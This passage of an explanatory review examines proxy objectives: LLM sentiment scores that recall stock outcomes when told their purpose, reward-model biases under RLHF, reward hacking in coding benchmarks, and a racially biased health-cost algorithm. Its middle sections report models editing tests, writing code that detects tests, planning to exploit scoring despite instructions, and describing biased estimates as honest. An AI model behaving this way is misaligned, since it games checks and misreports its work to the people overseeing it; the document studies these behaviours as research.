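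For earnings, the model scored the competitive pressure on each firm twice, with and without a sentence in the prompt about predicting earnings per share. Stronger competition should go with lower earnings, so an informative score should have a negative coefficient. The coefficient on the change in score from disclosing the goal was −0.188 before the cutoff and 0.056 after it. But the coefficient on the goal-blind score also shrank, from −0.457 to −0.117. By Cao and colleagues' reasoning, a goal-blind score should predict about equally well in both periods. Perhaps the goal-blind prompt also drew on known outcomes, or five quarters after the cutoff are too few to tell. In the forecasting test, the goal-aware scores did 5.37 worse than the others on a measure that cannot exceed 1, so extreme cases probably explain that result.

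### Why the advantage ends at the cutoff

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it further on human ratings that favour helpful answers. Cao and colleagues argue that a stated use therefore becomes part of what counts as a good answer. Under the goal-blind prompt, the score estimates the sentiment in the transcript. Under the goal-aware prompt, it gives up some of that accuracy for a closer correlation with returns. A simplified version of their argument is

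score = sentiment in the transcript + λ × *r*

Here *r* is any information the model retained from training about the firm's returns, and λ is how strongly the prompt draws on it. Raising λ improves predictions for periods before the cutoff, where *r* reflects actual outcomes, but adds nothing or only noise for later periods.

If disclosure had shifted weight towards phrases that generally precede high returns, the advantage should have persisted after the cutoff. Its disappearance suggests that *r* consists mostly of knowledge about particular firms or those months. The experiment doesn't show which passages of a transcript gained or lost weight.

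One example from GPT-5, a newer model, shows the recall directly. First Republic Bank held its earnings call on 24 April 2023, and regulators seized the bank on 1 May. Under the goal-aware prompt, GPT-5 scored the bank's April sentiment at −0.55, and its written reasoning included the phrase "their failure on May 1, 2023". Under the goal-blind prompt, the score was 0.3 and the reasoning used only the transcript. The researchers picked this single case as an illustration.

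They also varied the main experiment. The table gives the coefficient on the change in rank that each variation produced.

| Variation | Before cutoff | After cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose stated, GPT-4o-mini | 0.682 | 0.000 |
| Purpose hinted at, GPT-4o-mini | 0.709 | 0.096 |
| Purpose stated with self-audit, GPT-4o-mini | 0.373 | −0.015 |
| Purpose stated, Gemini 2.5 | 0.849 | −0.016 |

The hint was an earlier exchange in which the user asked whether sentiment scores predict stock returns. The effect was as large as with an explicit purpose, even though the scoring prompt itself did not state one. The self-audit told the model to look for places where its score relied on hindsight and correct for them, which cut the coefficient by about 45%. The remaining coefficient was significant only at the 10% level and did not differ significantly from the estimate after the cutoff, so it is weak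 evidence that the bias survives such an instruction.

The Gemini result matters because it comes from a larger, newer model by another company. However, Gemini 2.5 has a cutoff of January 2025, and the stated sample ends in December 2024. Cao and colleagues don't explain which months the later results come from.

Other work supports the role of recall. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) measured how strongly Llama 3.3 could recall each outcome. The model's forecasts of company investment were more informative where recall was stronger, but this link disappeared for outcomes after its training cutoff. *DatedGPT* (2026) trained models only on text up to a given date. A portfolio built from the scores of such a model had an average return of 0.283%, compared with 0.330% for a version also trained on later text. Repeating the disclosure experiment on date-limited models would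 show whether a stated purpose has any effect when there is no outcome to recall.

### Pleasing the user, or just different wording

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to fit its answers to what the user seems to want, could be part of the explanation. A user who mentions predicting returns presumably wants scores that predict them. A model can't produce such scores without information about returns, though, so sycophancy might explain a larger λ but not the useful content of *r*.

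Telling a model how its answer will be used can change the answer even when the model has nothing to recall. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models for estimates such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. They added a note that an estimate on one side of a threshold would send a donation to a good cause, and an estimate on the other side would send it to a bad one. The threshold was the model's own median answer without the note, so about half the answers should have landed on each side if the note had no effect. About 90% landed on the good side with Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 58% with GPT-5.6.

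To check for sycophancy, Betley and colleagues ran a version in which the estimate only decided whether the user or a friend would choose the charity. Claude models still leaned towards the user, though less than they had towards the good cause. Pleasing the user may therefore explain part of the effect, but Betley and colleagues attribute the main result to the models' own values.

In the stock experiment, the zero coefficient after the cutoff means that changes in score no longer predicted returns, but the added sentence may still have been changing the scores. Betley and colleagues also found that Claude often described an estimate as honest in its reasoning while revising it until it reached the favoured side. GPT-5's mention of the bank's failure is good evidence that it recalled the failure, but an outcome may also influence a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning trace.

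The remaining possibility is that any extra sentence would have changed the scores. Evidence on how much wording matters is mixed. Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer, one of whom works at OpenAI, report in *GPT as a measurement tool* that ratings do not depend on the exact prompt. They tried 100 wordings, from a 32-word instruction to 563 words of Shakespearean prose, according to *The signal is the ceiling* (2026). *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) found that prompts with the same meaning can produce different labels on interpretive tasks, and judging the sentiment of an earnings call seems to be an interpretive task.

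Cao and colleagues did not test a placebo, such as a sentence of similar length about an irrelevant use. Arbitrary wording effects are still unlikely to explain the result, because they would have to improve predictions only before the cutoff, and in two different models. It is less clear whether the model responds to the purpose or just to the mention of stock returns. The result with the hint is consistent with both, because that exchange did not connect returns to the scoring task.

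In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three language models judge the safety of the same 1,520 responses, with or without a sentence about the consequences of the scores. One judge, a version of DeepSeek-R1, flagged 33.1% of a set of subtly harmful responses as unsafe. This fell to 26.0% when the prompt said that low scores would lead to retraining, and to 23.3% when it said that high scores would lead to release to millions of users. The researchers had expected the release sentence to make judges stricter. They suggest that training has made the models tend to avoid conflict. But the two sentences had opposite implications and both lowered the rate, so perhaps any extra sentence about scores would have done so. A placebo sentence is useful for testing this.

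### Prompts about loans, jobs and patients

Very few experiments vary the stated goal in a prompt about a person and then measure which facts drive the answer. The closest match is in hiring, where *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026) asked Gemini 2.0 Flash for a hiring probability on a ten-point scale for 172,800 pairings of synthetic freelancer profiles and project briefs. Each attribute varied independently, so the average difference in score between its values measures how much the model used it.

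Too little experience lowered a software developer's score by 2.25 points, having no record on the platform lowered it by 1.2, and a poor match of skills lowered it by 0.7. Having no record is the freelancer's equivalent of a thin credit file, and one completed project halved the penalty for it. Female and Arabic names changed the average score by 0.002 points or less.

These weights changed with the brief. Briefs for remote contracts increased the weight on skills, experience and reputation, and briefs from large firms increased the penalty for inexperience. The stated goal, a hiring probability, stayed the same. Hoffmann and colleagues note that asking for a "quality score" or a "fit assessment" might lead the model to use different criteria, but they didn't test this. In a preliminary analysis, they asked the model to rank candidates instead of scoring them one at a time, and it relied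 more on skills and on sociodemographic characteristics. Ranking changes the task rather than the stated purpose, but the result suggests that the form of a request can affect feature use.

Most other studies keep the goal fixed and add an instruction to be fair, with inconsistent results. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2025) used real mortgage applications and varied the applicant's race, either stating it or signalling it through names and locations. The models recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants, especially on riskier loans. An earlier version of the study, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (Bowen, Price and colleagues, 2025), reports that telling the model to make unbiased decisions eliminated the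 gap in approvals and reduced the gap in interest rates.

The same approach has worked less well in hiring. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that five models favoured female names on Japanese résumés and that a fairness instruction did not fix this. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) also advises against relying on prompts alone. The wording of an audit prompt can also affect the result. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) found that models used more gender-neutral pronouns when the prompt was obviously a test or obviously about gender.

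Asking the model what it relied on is also an unreliable way to find out which features it used. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), Gemma 3 12B favoured loan applications in fluent English over the same applications with errors by 3.5 percentage points, but mentioned language in only 1% of cases. Writing quality can be a proxy for education or nationality, and a lender that read only the model's explanations would probably miss its effect.

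Studies of medical prompts leave the same gap. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) compares a plain emergency triage prompt with one that tells the model to ignore demographics, but both ask for the same urgency rating. *DecisionFlow* (2025) does vary the aim, but its prompts ask a model to pick out the facts about patients that matter most for a stated value, such as "high moral deservingness". Because the model is instructed to shift its emphasis, the results don't show what it would do if it were told only the purpose.

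A direct test would give a model the same applicants and tell it that the scores are for predicting default, late payment or dollars lost, while varying each fact independently. It should also include a placebo, as *AgentFairBench* (2026) did when it varied how a model reasons about loans and triage. That study paired a 101-character request for step-by-step reasoning with a 107-character control instruction.

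### Leaving the purpose out

Cao and colleagues recommend generating scores without telling the model what they are for, whenever feasible, and testing them on later data. Since a hint was enough to change the scores, keeping that purpose hidden also means starting a fresh conversation with no stored memory of the project. Ludwig and Mullainathan add that researchers need a small validation sample, because without one they can't assess the errors in a model's labels, and the choice of model or prompt can greatly change the conclusions.

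Testing on later data is slow, because a lender with a 12-month default target has to wait more than a year after the model's cutoff for its first results, and by then it may want a newer model. Recall is probably a smaller problem for ordinary borrowers than for listed companies, because ordinary borrowers' repayment histories are unlikely to appear in the training text. The giraffe experiment suggests that a stated consequence could still affect these borrowers' scores.

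Leaving out the purpose does more harm when the purpose defines the task. Business sentiment has a meaning apart from stock returns, but "low-risk" has several meanings, and if a lender doesn't specify one, the model's training will determine which one it uses. The lender can ask for the chance that a borrower will fall 90 days behind within 12 months, without saying how it will use the number. That prompt is not goal-blind, because it still specifies the outcome the lender wants to predict, and the lender has to check the scores against later repayments to find out whether they work.

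## Experiments on optimising against a learned reward

A predictor that treats length as a sign of quality scores some long, poor answers too high and some short, good ones too low, but the damage stays limited while nobody writes answers to suit it. If developers then train a second model to raise the predictor's score, that model's answers get longer whether or not they get better. This turns reliance on a proxy into proxy exploitation. Here training pushes a model towards the proxy, whereas in the stock experiment one sentence about the purpose changed a model's scores without any training.

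### How a small preference grows

Developers usually start with pairs of answers to the same prompt and ask people, or another model, which answer in each pair is better. They use these choices to train a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, according to *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026):

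chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)), where *d* = reward of A − reward of B

A lead of 1 point corresponds to a 73% chance of being chosen. Training fits these chances to the recorded choices, typically with the log loss. If people picked the longer answer somewhat more often, for whatever reason, length helps predict their choices, so training gives it weight.

The developers then train the language model itself, a step called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. To limit the change, the objective usually subtracts β times a measure of how far the language model has moved from its starting point. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the result of doing this perfectly:

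new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β)

Suppose a language model initially writes a long answer and an equally good short one equally often, and the reward model gives the long one an extra point. The reward model then predicts that people prefer the long answer 73% of the time, a moderate error given that the correct figure is 50%. Training raises the share of long answers to 88% with β at 0.5, and to more than 99.99% with β at 0.1.

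Singhal and colleagues found in 2023 that reward models scored longer answers higher, and that language models trained with them became wordier. Developers have since tried to remove this bias, with mixed results.

### Proxy features in current reward models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models in *One Bias After Another*, four of them near the top of a public ranking. To test for length bias, they used school maths questions, each with a correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect answer of similar length (184 words) and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words). A reward model without a length bias would prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often whether or not the correct answer was padded.

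The oldest of the five models usually chose the correct answer when it was padded, but did little better than chance when it was short. Several newer models had the opposite bias and chose the incorrect answer more often when the correct one was long. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected.

Other proxy features have had less attention. Adding a phrase of doubt to the correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%, and all five preferred a wrong answer without a hedge to the same wrong answer with one. To measure agreement with the user, Fein and colleagues kept only questions that a reward model got right by itself, then had the user suggest a wrong answer. The reward models scored the user's answer higher in 24% to 63% of cases. The filter makes this result more convincing because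 it rules out the explanation that the models couldn't identify the right answer.

Formatting can also bias reward models. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* lists paragraph breaks, bold text, exclamation marks and words repeated from the question as possible sources of bias. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) gives results on what appears to be RM-Bench, a test whose hard items pair a plain correct answer with a more elaborate wrong one, and whose easy items do the reverse. An ordinary reward model scored 87.6% on the easy items and 42.0% on the hard ones, where guessing would get 50%. After debiasing, it scored 74.0% and 54.3%. A cruder correction for length alone gave 46.3% and 72.0%, so it mostly replaced one bias with its opposite. The average over easy, normal and hard items fell from 66.5% to 65.7% with debiasing and to 61.7% with the length correction.

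### What an incomplete reward leaves out

Besides giving weight to features that shouldn't count, as these reward models do, a reward can fail by omitting features that should. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes that a person values. More of any attribute is better, but limited resources force trade-offs between them, and each attribute has a minimum value. The machine optimises an objective that counts only some of the attributes, until that objective approaches its highest possible value.

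Suppose an answer has accuracy *a* and polish *p*, and its true value is *a* + *p*, but the reward counts only polish. Neither attribute can be negative, and effort is limited, so *a*² + *p*² can't exceed 100. The paper uses the same kind of budget for a content recommender with four attributes.

| Polish (the reward) | Highest possible accuracy | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 9.8 | 11.8 |
| 6.0 | 8.0 | 14.0 |
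| 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 9.0 | 4.4 | 13.4 |
| 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 |

The true value rises at first because the starting answers have too little polish. Beyond about 7.1, the loss of accuracy outweighs each gain in polish, and the final answers are worse than the first ones even though the reward has risen fivefold.

The zero in the last row illustrates the paper's first theorem, that if the machine settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. The second theorem gives the condition under which this is disastrous. For every incomplete proxy and any level of true value, however low, optimising the proxy will eventually push true value below that level if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds exactly when, for each level of value, the feasible states at or above it form a closed and bounded set.

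That condition excludes some ordinary cases. If the budget were *a* + *p* = 10, each point of accuracy given up would add a point of polish, and true value would stay at 10. The theorem also assumes that optimisation continues to the end. A developer who stopped at a polish of 6 in the example would have gained from an incomplete reward. The result is therefore a reason for caution about how far to optimise a proxy, but it doesn't show that every incomplete proxy does harm in practice.

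### When a useful proxy stops being useful

People choose a proxy because it seems to work on the behaviour they have seen. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) builds its definition of reward hacking on this, starting from a base policy, an existing way of acting such as ordinary human driving. A reward is a correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation *r* with the true reward across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy.

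In the example, polish is a correlated proxy for true value among answers with a polish between 1 and 3, because the more polished answers have a higher true value. If the base policy is the first row, full optimisation is reward hacking because true value falls from 11.8 to 10.0. Stopping at a polish of 9 is not reward hacking, because the true value of 13.4 is below the peak but still above 11.8. The definition therefore permits some over-optimisation, but it gives a clear threshold and excludes rewards that never tracked the goal.

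Pan and colleagues (2022) studied a case of proxy exploitation in a traffic simulator. The designers want short journey times and reward the average speed of all vehicles, because the two are correlated in normal traffic. The trained cars block the motorway's on-ramps. Traffic on the motorway then moves freely and average speed rises, while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that staying close to the base policy limits the damage. With gains measured in standard deviations under the base policy,

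gain in true reward ≥ (1/*r*) × [gain in proxy − √((1 − *r*²) × χ²)]

where χ² measures how far the new policy's situations and actions depart from the old one's. If *r* is 0.8 and the proxy gains 1, true reward must rise by at least 0.5 when χ² is 1. When χ² is 4, the formula allows a loss of 0.25. They then trained policies with various penalties for departing from the base policy. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better.

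| Task | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, best penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic measures | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model (RLHF) | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tested |

Without a penalty, optimising the proxy was worse than doing nothing in every task. With the best penalty, it was better than doing nothing, and for traffic and insulin it did almost as well as training on the true reward. However, the researchers used the true reward to identify the best penalty, and a developer who could do that would have little need for a proxy.

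For the language model, Laidlaw and colleagues followed Gao and colleagues in using a larger reward model as the "true reward". In 2022, Gao and colleagues had found that as training kept raising the smaller model's score, the larger model's score rose and then fell, as true value does in the polish example. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train on the larger model's score because they found that a policy could exploit it too.

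### Correcting one bias at a time

One response is to build better reward models, and some corrections help. Fein and colleagues found the direction in a reward model's internal numbers that separates long answers from short ones, and removed it. They had each reward model pick the best of 64 answers. The average correlation between length and reward among answers to the same prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04, and the quality of the chosen answers, adjusted for length, improved for four of the five reward models. Accuracy on maths questions rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. The same approach failed when used to correct for agreement with the user, because it couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other losses.

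A correction can also shift the problem elsewhere. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, against a leading reward model and subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens (word pieces) in an answer. They used three values of λ, with four runs each.

| Measure | No penalty (λ = 0) | Largest penalty (λ = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
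| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUC of confidence for correctness | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change. Training without the length penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the drop in trivia accuracy. The researchers argue that the penalty shifted optimisation from making answers longer to making them more confident, because hedges take up words and reward models dislike them anyway. That is plausible, but confidence rose only slightly, while trivia accuracy fell a lot. Perhaps the shorter answers also left out useful intermediate steps.

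Response length is also correlated with agreement. Eight models wrote 14,375 responses to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and the responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A length penalty could therefore favour sycophantic responses, although sycophancy didn't change significantly in the training experiment.

Developers usually check a correction by running the reward model on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such check can distinguish a real improvement from a bias that has moved, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer. In the proof, the same corrected reward helps one language model and harms another that differs only in its starting point. Developers therefore need to train or select with the corrected reward and then measure both quality and the features they didn't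 target. None of the 30 published corrections the researchers reviewed came with all of this evidence. The corrections may still have worked, and twelve of the studies reported better results after optimisation, but none of the 30 can rule out a new bias.

### Tests as rewards

Developers can avoid learned preferences where a computer can check the work. Coding models get their reward for passing tests, and bold text or flattery doesn't affect the test results. But tests are still a proxy, because the user wants a program that works. *SpecBench* (2026) measures this gap on 30 large programming tasks by subtracting an agent's pass rate on hidden tests from its pass rate on visible ones. The gap grew with task complexity.

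In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered tests in existing coding benchmarks to contradict the written specification, and instructed models to follow the specification. A model could pass only by ignoring its instructions, so every pass counted as exploitation. On realistic repairs to large programs, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks when one expected value was wrong and 54% when two tests contradicted each other. On short, self-contained problems with one wrong value, it passed 2.9%. Claude models mostly edited the tests, whereas OpenAI's models also wrote code that detected the tests and behaved differently for them.

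Training on rewards seems to increase proxy exploitation in general. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings, five of which don't involve coding. In one, a customer service model could withhold the rating page link from angry customers. In another, a sales model could reach its quota only by recording invalid sales. The researchers compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. Exploitation rose in all four, by 32% to 170% of its earlier rate. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others, which fits the idea that the models learned to exploit from coding rewards. Part of the increase may reflect skill, since some models before this training couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to exploit anything.

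It is unclear whether newer models exploit less. *EvilGenie* (2025) found a downward trend in exploitation among Anthropic's reasoning models, but noted that the behaviour might only have moved to harder tasks. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave recent models 20 difficult programming tasks in a closed environment with no answers to find. Nearly every model still looked for leaked answers, mostly on the hardest tasks.

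### Rewording the goal

If models exploit tests because the instructions are vague, clearer instructions should stop them. Zhong and colleagues tried four wordings on short problems with contradictory tests. The loosest told the model to follow the specification and pass all tests, and the second left out the instruction to pass them. GPT-5 and o3, an older OpenAI model, exploited the tests more than 85% of the time with either wording. With the strictest wording, which told the model to stop and explain if it found a flawed test, GPT-5's rate fell to 1% and o3's to 33%.

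The loosest wording partly explains its own result, because it asks for two things that can't both be done. The second wording is more informative, since it didn't ask the models to pass the tests and they still treated passing as the goal, presumably because of their training. The strict wording may have worked because it gave the models something else to do when the tests were wrong.

Wording mattered much less on the realistic repairs. Replacing a loose prompt with the strict one lowered GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. Letting models end the task by flagging it for a human worked better for some of them. GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less.

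Telling models not to exploit their scoring has had inconsistent effects. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a task that asked o3 to speed up a training program. METR added different instructions to the task and ran each version 20 times. Telling o3 not to cheat, or to solve the task as intended, made almost no difference, and most runs still included a plan to exploit the scoring. Misunderstanding is an unlikely cause, since o3 answered no all ten times when METR asked whether one such plan matched the user's intention.

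A one-week replication that BlueDot published also found that clearer rules didn't help, as o3 exploited the task in all 10 runs. Adding a warning that cheating would lead to disqualification reduced this to 3 of 10. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it comes from one task and one model, and another language model judged the runs. Still, it suggests that a stated consequence can matter more than a clearer description of the goal.

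Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues wrote prompts that forbade the specific exploit in each of their eight settings. Exploitation fell for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. It fell almost to zero in the sales setting but only slightly in the coding ones. Unlike people writing real prompts, the researchers knew which exploit to forbid.

More recent models look better on a narrower measure. *The Troy Moment* (Zhang, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on seven of the contradictory repair tasks. In the 46 usable runs without misleading messages or news of other agents, no model edited the protected tests. What Claude Fable 5.1 did instead depended on the wording of the rules. It referred the problem to a human in all 13 runs under Zhang's own detailed rules, but in none of the 7 runs under the strict wording from *ImpossibleBench*, which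 told it to stop. However, the study counted only edits to the tests, so it would have missed code that recognises a test and treats it specially, a method GPT-5 had often used.

Pressure to meet a numerical target may also matter, though the evidence is weaker. *EAIR* (2026) put ten models into teams of customer service agents with a shared cap on compensation payments. Each payment was within the rules, but together they exceeded the cap in 21 of 30 runs under mild pressure to meet targets and in 26 of 30 under strong pressure. That difference could easily be chance. It also can't be attributed to wording alone, because the strong version added warnings from a manager and consequences on a dashboard. The extra payments didn't help, since the teams met their service targets 7.3% of the time in both conditions. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous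 AI Agents* (2025) isolates the wording better. It keeps the files, tools and rules fixed and changes only whether the prompt demands a result or says that the result would be rewarded.

Developers can also restrict access to the tests instead of relying on wording. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, successful exploitation fell almost to zero, but the models also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. Letting the models read but not edit the tests restored that performance. Read-only access worked well against Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly exploited tests by editing them, but it couldn't stop a model from writing code to fit the tests it had read.

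## Audits of health care algorithms

Patients' records often contain both the target that a developer chose for a model and evidence closer to the intended outcome, such as diagnoses and blood tests. An auditor can compare a deployed model's scores with both, much as researchers use hidden tests to check whether a program that passes the visible tests works.

### An algorithm that chose patients for extra care

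American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes that give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so they use commercial software to help decide who gets one. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) audited one of the largest. The software is proprietary, so auditors usually have to study it from the outside, but these researchers had the scores, the inputs, the target and the patients' medical records.

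"Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations" compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm scored each patient from the previous year's insurance claims, which included age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs, but not race. Patients at or above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for a care management programme. For those between the 55th and 97th percentiles, the hospital asked their doctors to consider whether they would benefit.

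The health systems wanted to find the patients the programme would help most. They assumed these were the patients with the greatest needs, and the manufacturer used total medical spending in the coming year as a proxy for need. This choice was defensible because saving money is one of the programme's aims, sicker people cost more on average, and insurance claims record costs well. It was also the industry's usual approach. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms, it judged them by how well they predicted cost.

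### Right about cost, wrong about need

The audit compared Black and white patients who had the same score.

| Outcome at the same score | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in the coming year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost in the coming year, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

Black and white patients with the same score had similar costs, so checking the algorithm against its target, cost, would have found almost nothing wrong. But at the cut-off for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients. At any given score they also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia. Comparing average scores would not have revealed the problem either. Black patients scored slightly higher on average, at the 52nd percentile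 compared with the 50th for white patients, but they also had more chronic conditions, with an average of 1.9 compared with 1.2.

The score could predict cost accurately but misjudge need because Black and white patients received different amounts of care. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, spending on Black patients was $1,801 a year lower. Suppose, to simplify, that each condition adds $2,000 to a patient's annual bill, and that a Black patient's bill is $1,800 lower at every level of illness. A white patient with 3 conditions then costs $6,000, and so does a Black patient with 3.9. An accurate model of cost gives them the same score. Leaving out race doesn't prevent this, since past costs and procedures reflect how much care a person has received.

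Obermeyer and colleagues could not say exactly why spending differed between Black and white patients. Poorer patients may struggle to get time off work or transport to a clinic even when they are insured. Trust and doctors' behaviour may also matter. In one trial, Black patients randomly assigned to Black doctors accepted more preventive care than those assigned to white doctors. Black patients also had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, which suggests that some got care only when their illness had become serious.

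To estimate who would have qualified without the gap in health, the researchers replaced white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The Black share of patients who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%, which is the study's most quoted result.

That figure measures the size of the gap and is not a forecast of what a better model would do. The swaps relied on patients' actual health, which a model has to predict. They also only replaced white patients with Black patients, so a very sick white patient below the cut-off stayed there.

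### The same data with other targets

To test the effect of changing the target, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data. The models used the same training method, excluded race, and differed only in their target. One target was avoidable costs, meaning those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The researchers tested the models on a held-out third of the data. The table shows what share of all costs and chronic conditions in the test data belonged to the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

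| Target in training | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the group. The model trained on chronic conditions predicted total costs less accurately, but it captured almost as much of the avoidable cost as the model trained on total costs (18.2% against 18.7%). These programmes work mainly by preventing emergencies, so a hospital that wanted to save money would have lost very little by predicting health instead of total costs.

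The table shows the outcome of each choice of target but not the models' weights. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues later reanalyzed the case and found that leaving out past spending and some other features identified more high-need patients, which suggests that part of the harm came through those features.

Doctors knew their patients and made most of the enrolment decisions, but they seem to have done little to correct the scores. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and by the paper's test the difference could easily be chance. If doctors had instead picked the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level, the share would have been 26.9%. This comparison is a little unfair to doctors because eligibility rules and other practical matters also affected enrolment.

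### Working with the manufacturer

The researchers contacted the manufacturer only after finishing their analysis. The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients, and found the same problem. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores.

The researchers and the company then tried a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, keeping the sample, features and training process the same. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. This is strong evidence that the target caused most of the bias, and the company had little reason to exaggerate the fault. The test somewhat favours the new target, because the target included health and the test measured bias by the number of conditions. Blood pressure or blood sugar would have been a more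 independent measure.

Obermeyer and colleagues hoped that the manufacturer would include the improvements in a future version, and they continued the collaboration without pay. Their paper does not report a release, and it is unclear how many health systems have since changed their prediction targets. Researchers continue to model how much care people use, as in *Ensemble Machine Learning Models for Predicting Patients With High Usage* (2026). Usage is a sensible target for planning staff and budgets, but like cost, it understates the needs of people who struggle to get care, because they use less of it.

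### What the audit adds to a simulation

The audit found that equally sick patients at this hospital received different amounts of care, and that the difference was $1,801 a year. A simulation could not have established this, because the person running it would have had to choose the number, just as Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had to choose the link between neighbourhood and offending in their court example. The audit also covers the decisions that followed from the scores, including how few changes the doctors made.

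Researchers who run a simulation define the intended outcome, so they can measure a model's error exactly. They can also vary the bias in the labels while everything else stays the same. An auditor can only compare one record with another. In this audit, researchers also could not observe how much a patient would have gained from a place that went to someone else. The claim that the sickest patients benefit most remained an assumption, and testing it would require a trial that assigned places at random.

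### Predicting who gets a diagnosis

Medical records can be a flawed measure of illness because they list only the illnesses that a doctor has diagnosed. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017) demonstrated this problem in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* by fitting a regression to emergency patients' records to predict who would later have a recorded stroke. The top predictors included accidental injury, a benign breast lump, colonoscopy and sinusitis.

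An injury can occasionally cause a stroke, for example by damaging an artery in the neck, but it is hard to see how a benign breast lump or a colonoscopy could. The more likely explanation is that a stroke is recorded only if the patient notices something wrong and goes to hospital, and a doctor then suspects a stroke, orders a scan and enters the diagnosis. People who see a doctor about blocked sinuses or have a colonoscopy are probably also more likely to go to hospital with a numb arm.

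Suppose that half of all patients seek care readily and half reluctantly, and that 2% of each half have a stroke. Doctors record 90% of the strokes among the ready patients and 60% among the reluctant ones. If 30% of the ready patients and 10% of the reluctant ones have sinusitis in their records, the recorded stroke rate is 1.65% for people with recorded sinusitis and 1.46% for people without it, although the actual rate is 2% in both groups. Using sinusitis therefore makes a model's predictions of recorded strokes more accurate but its predictions of actual strokes less accurate.

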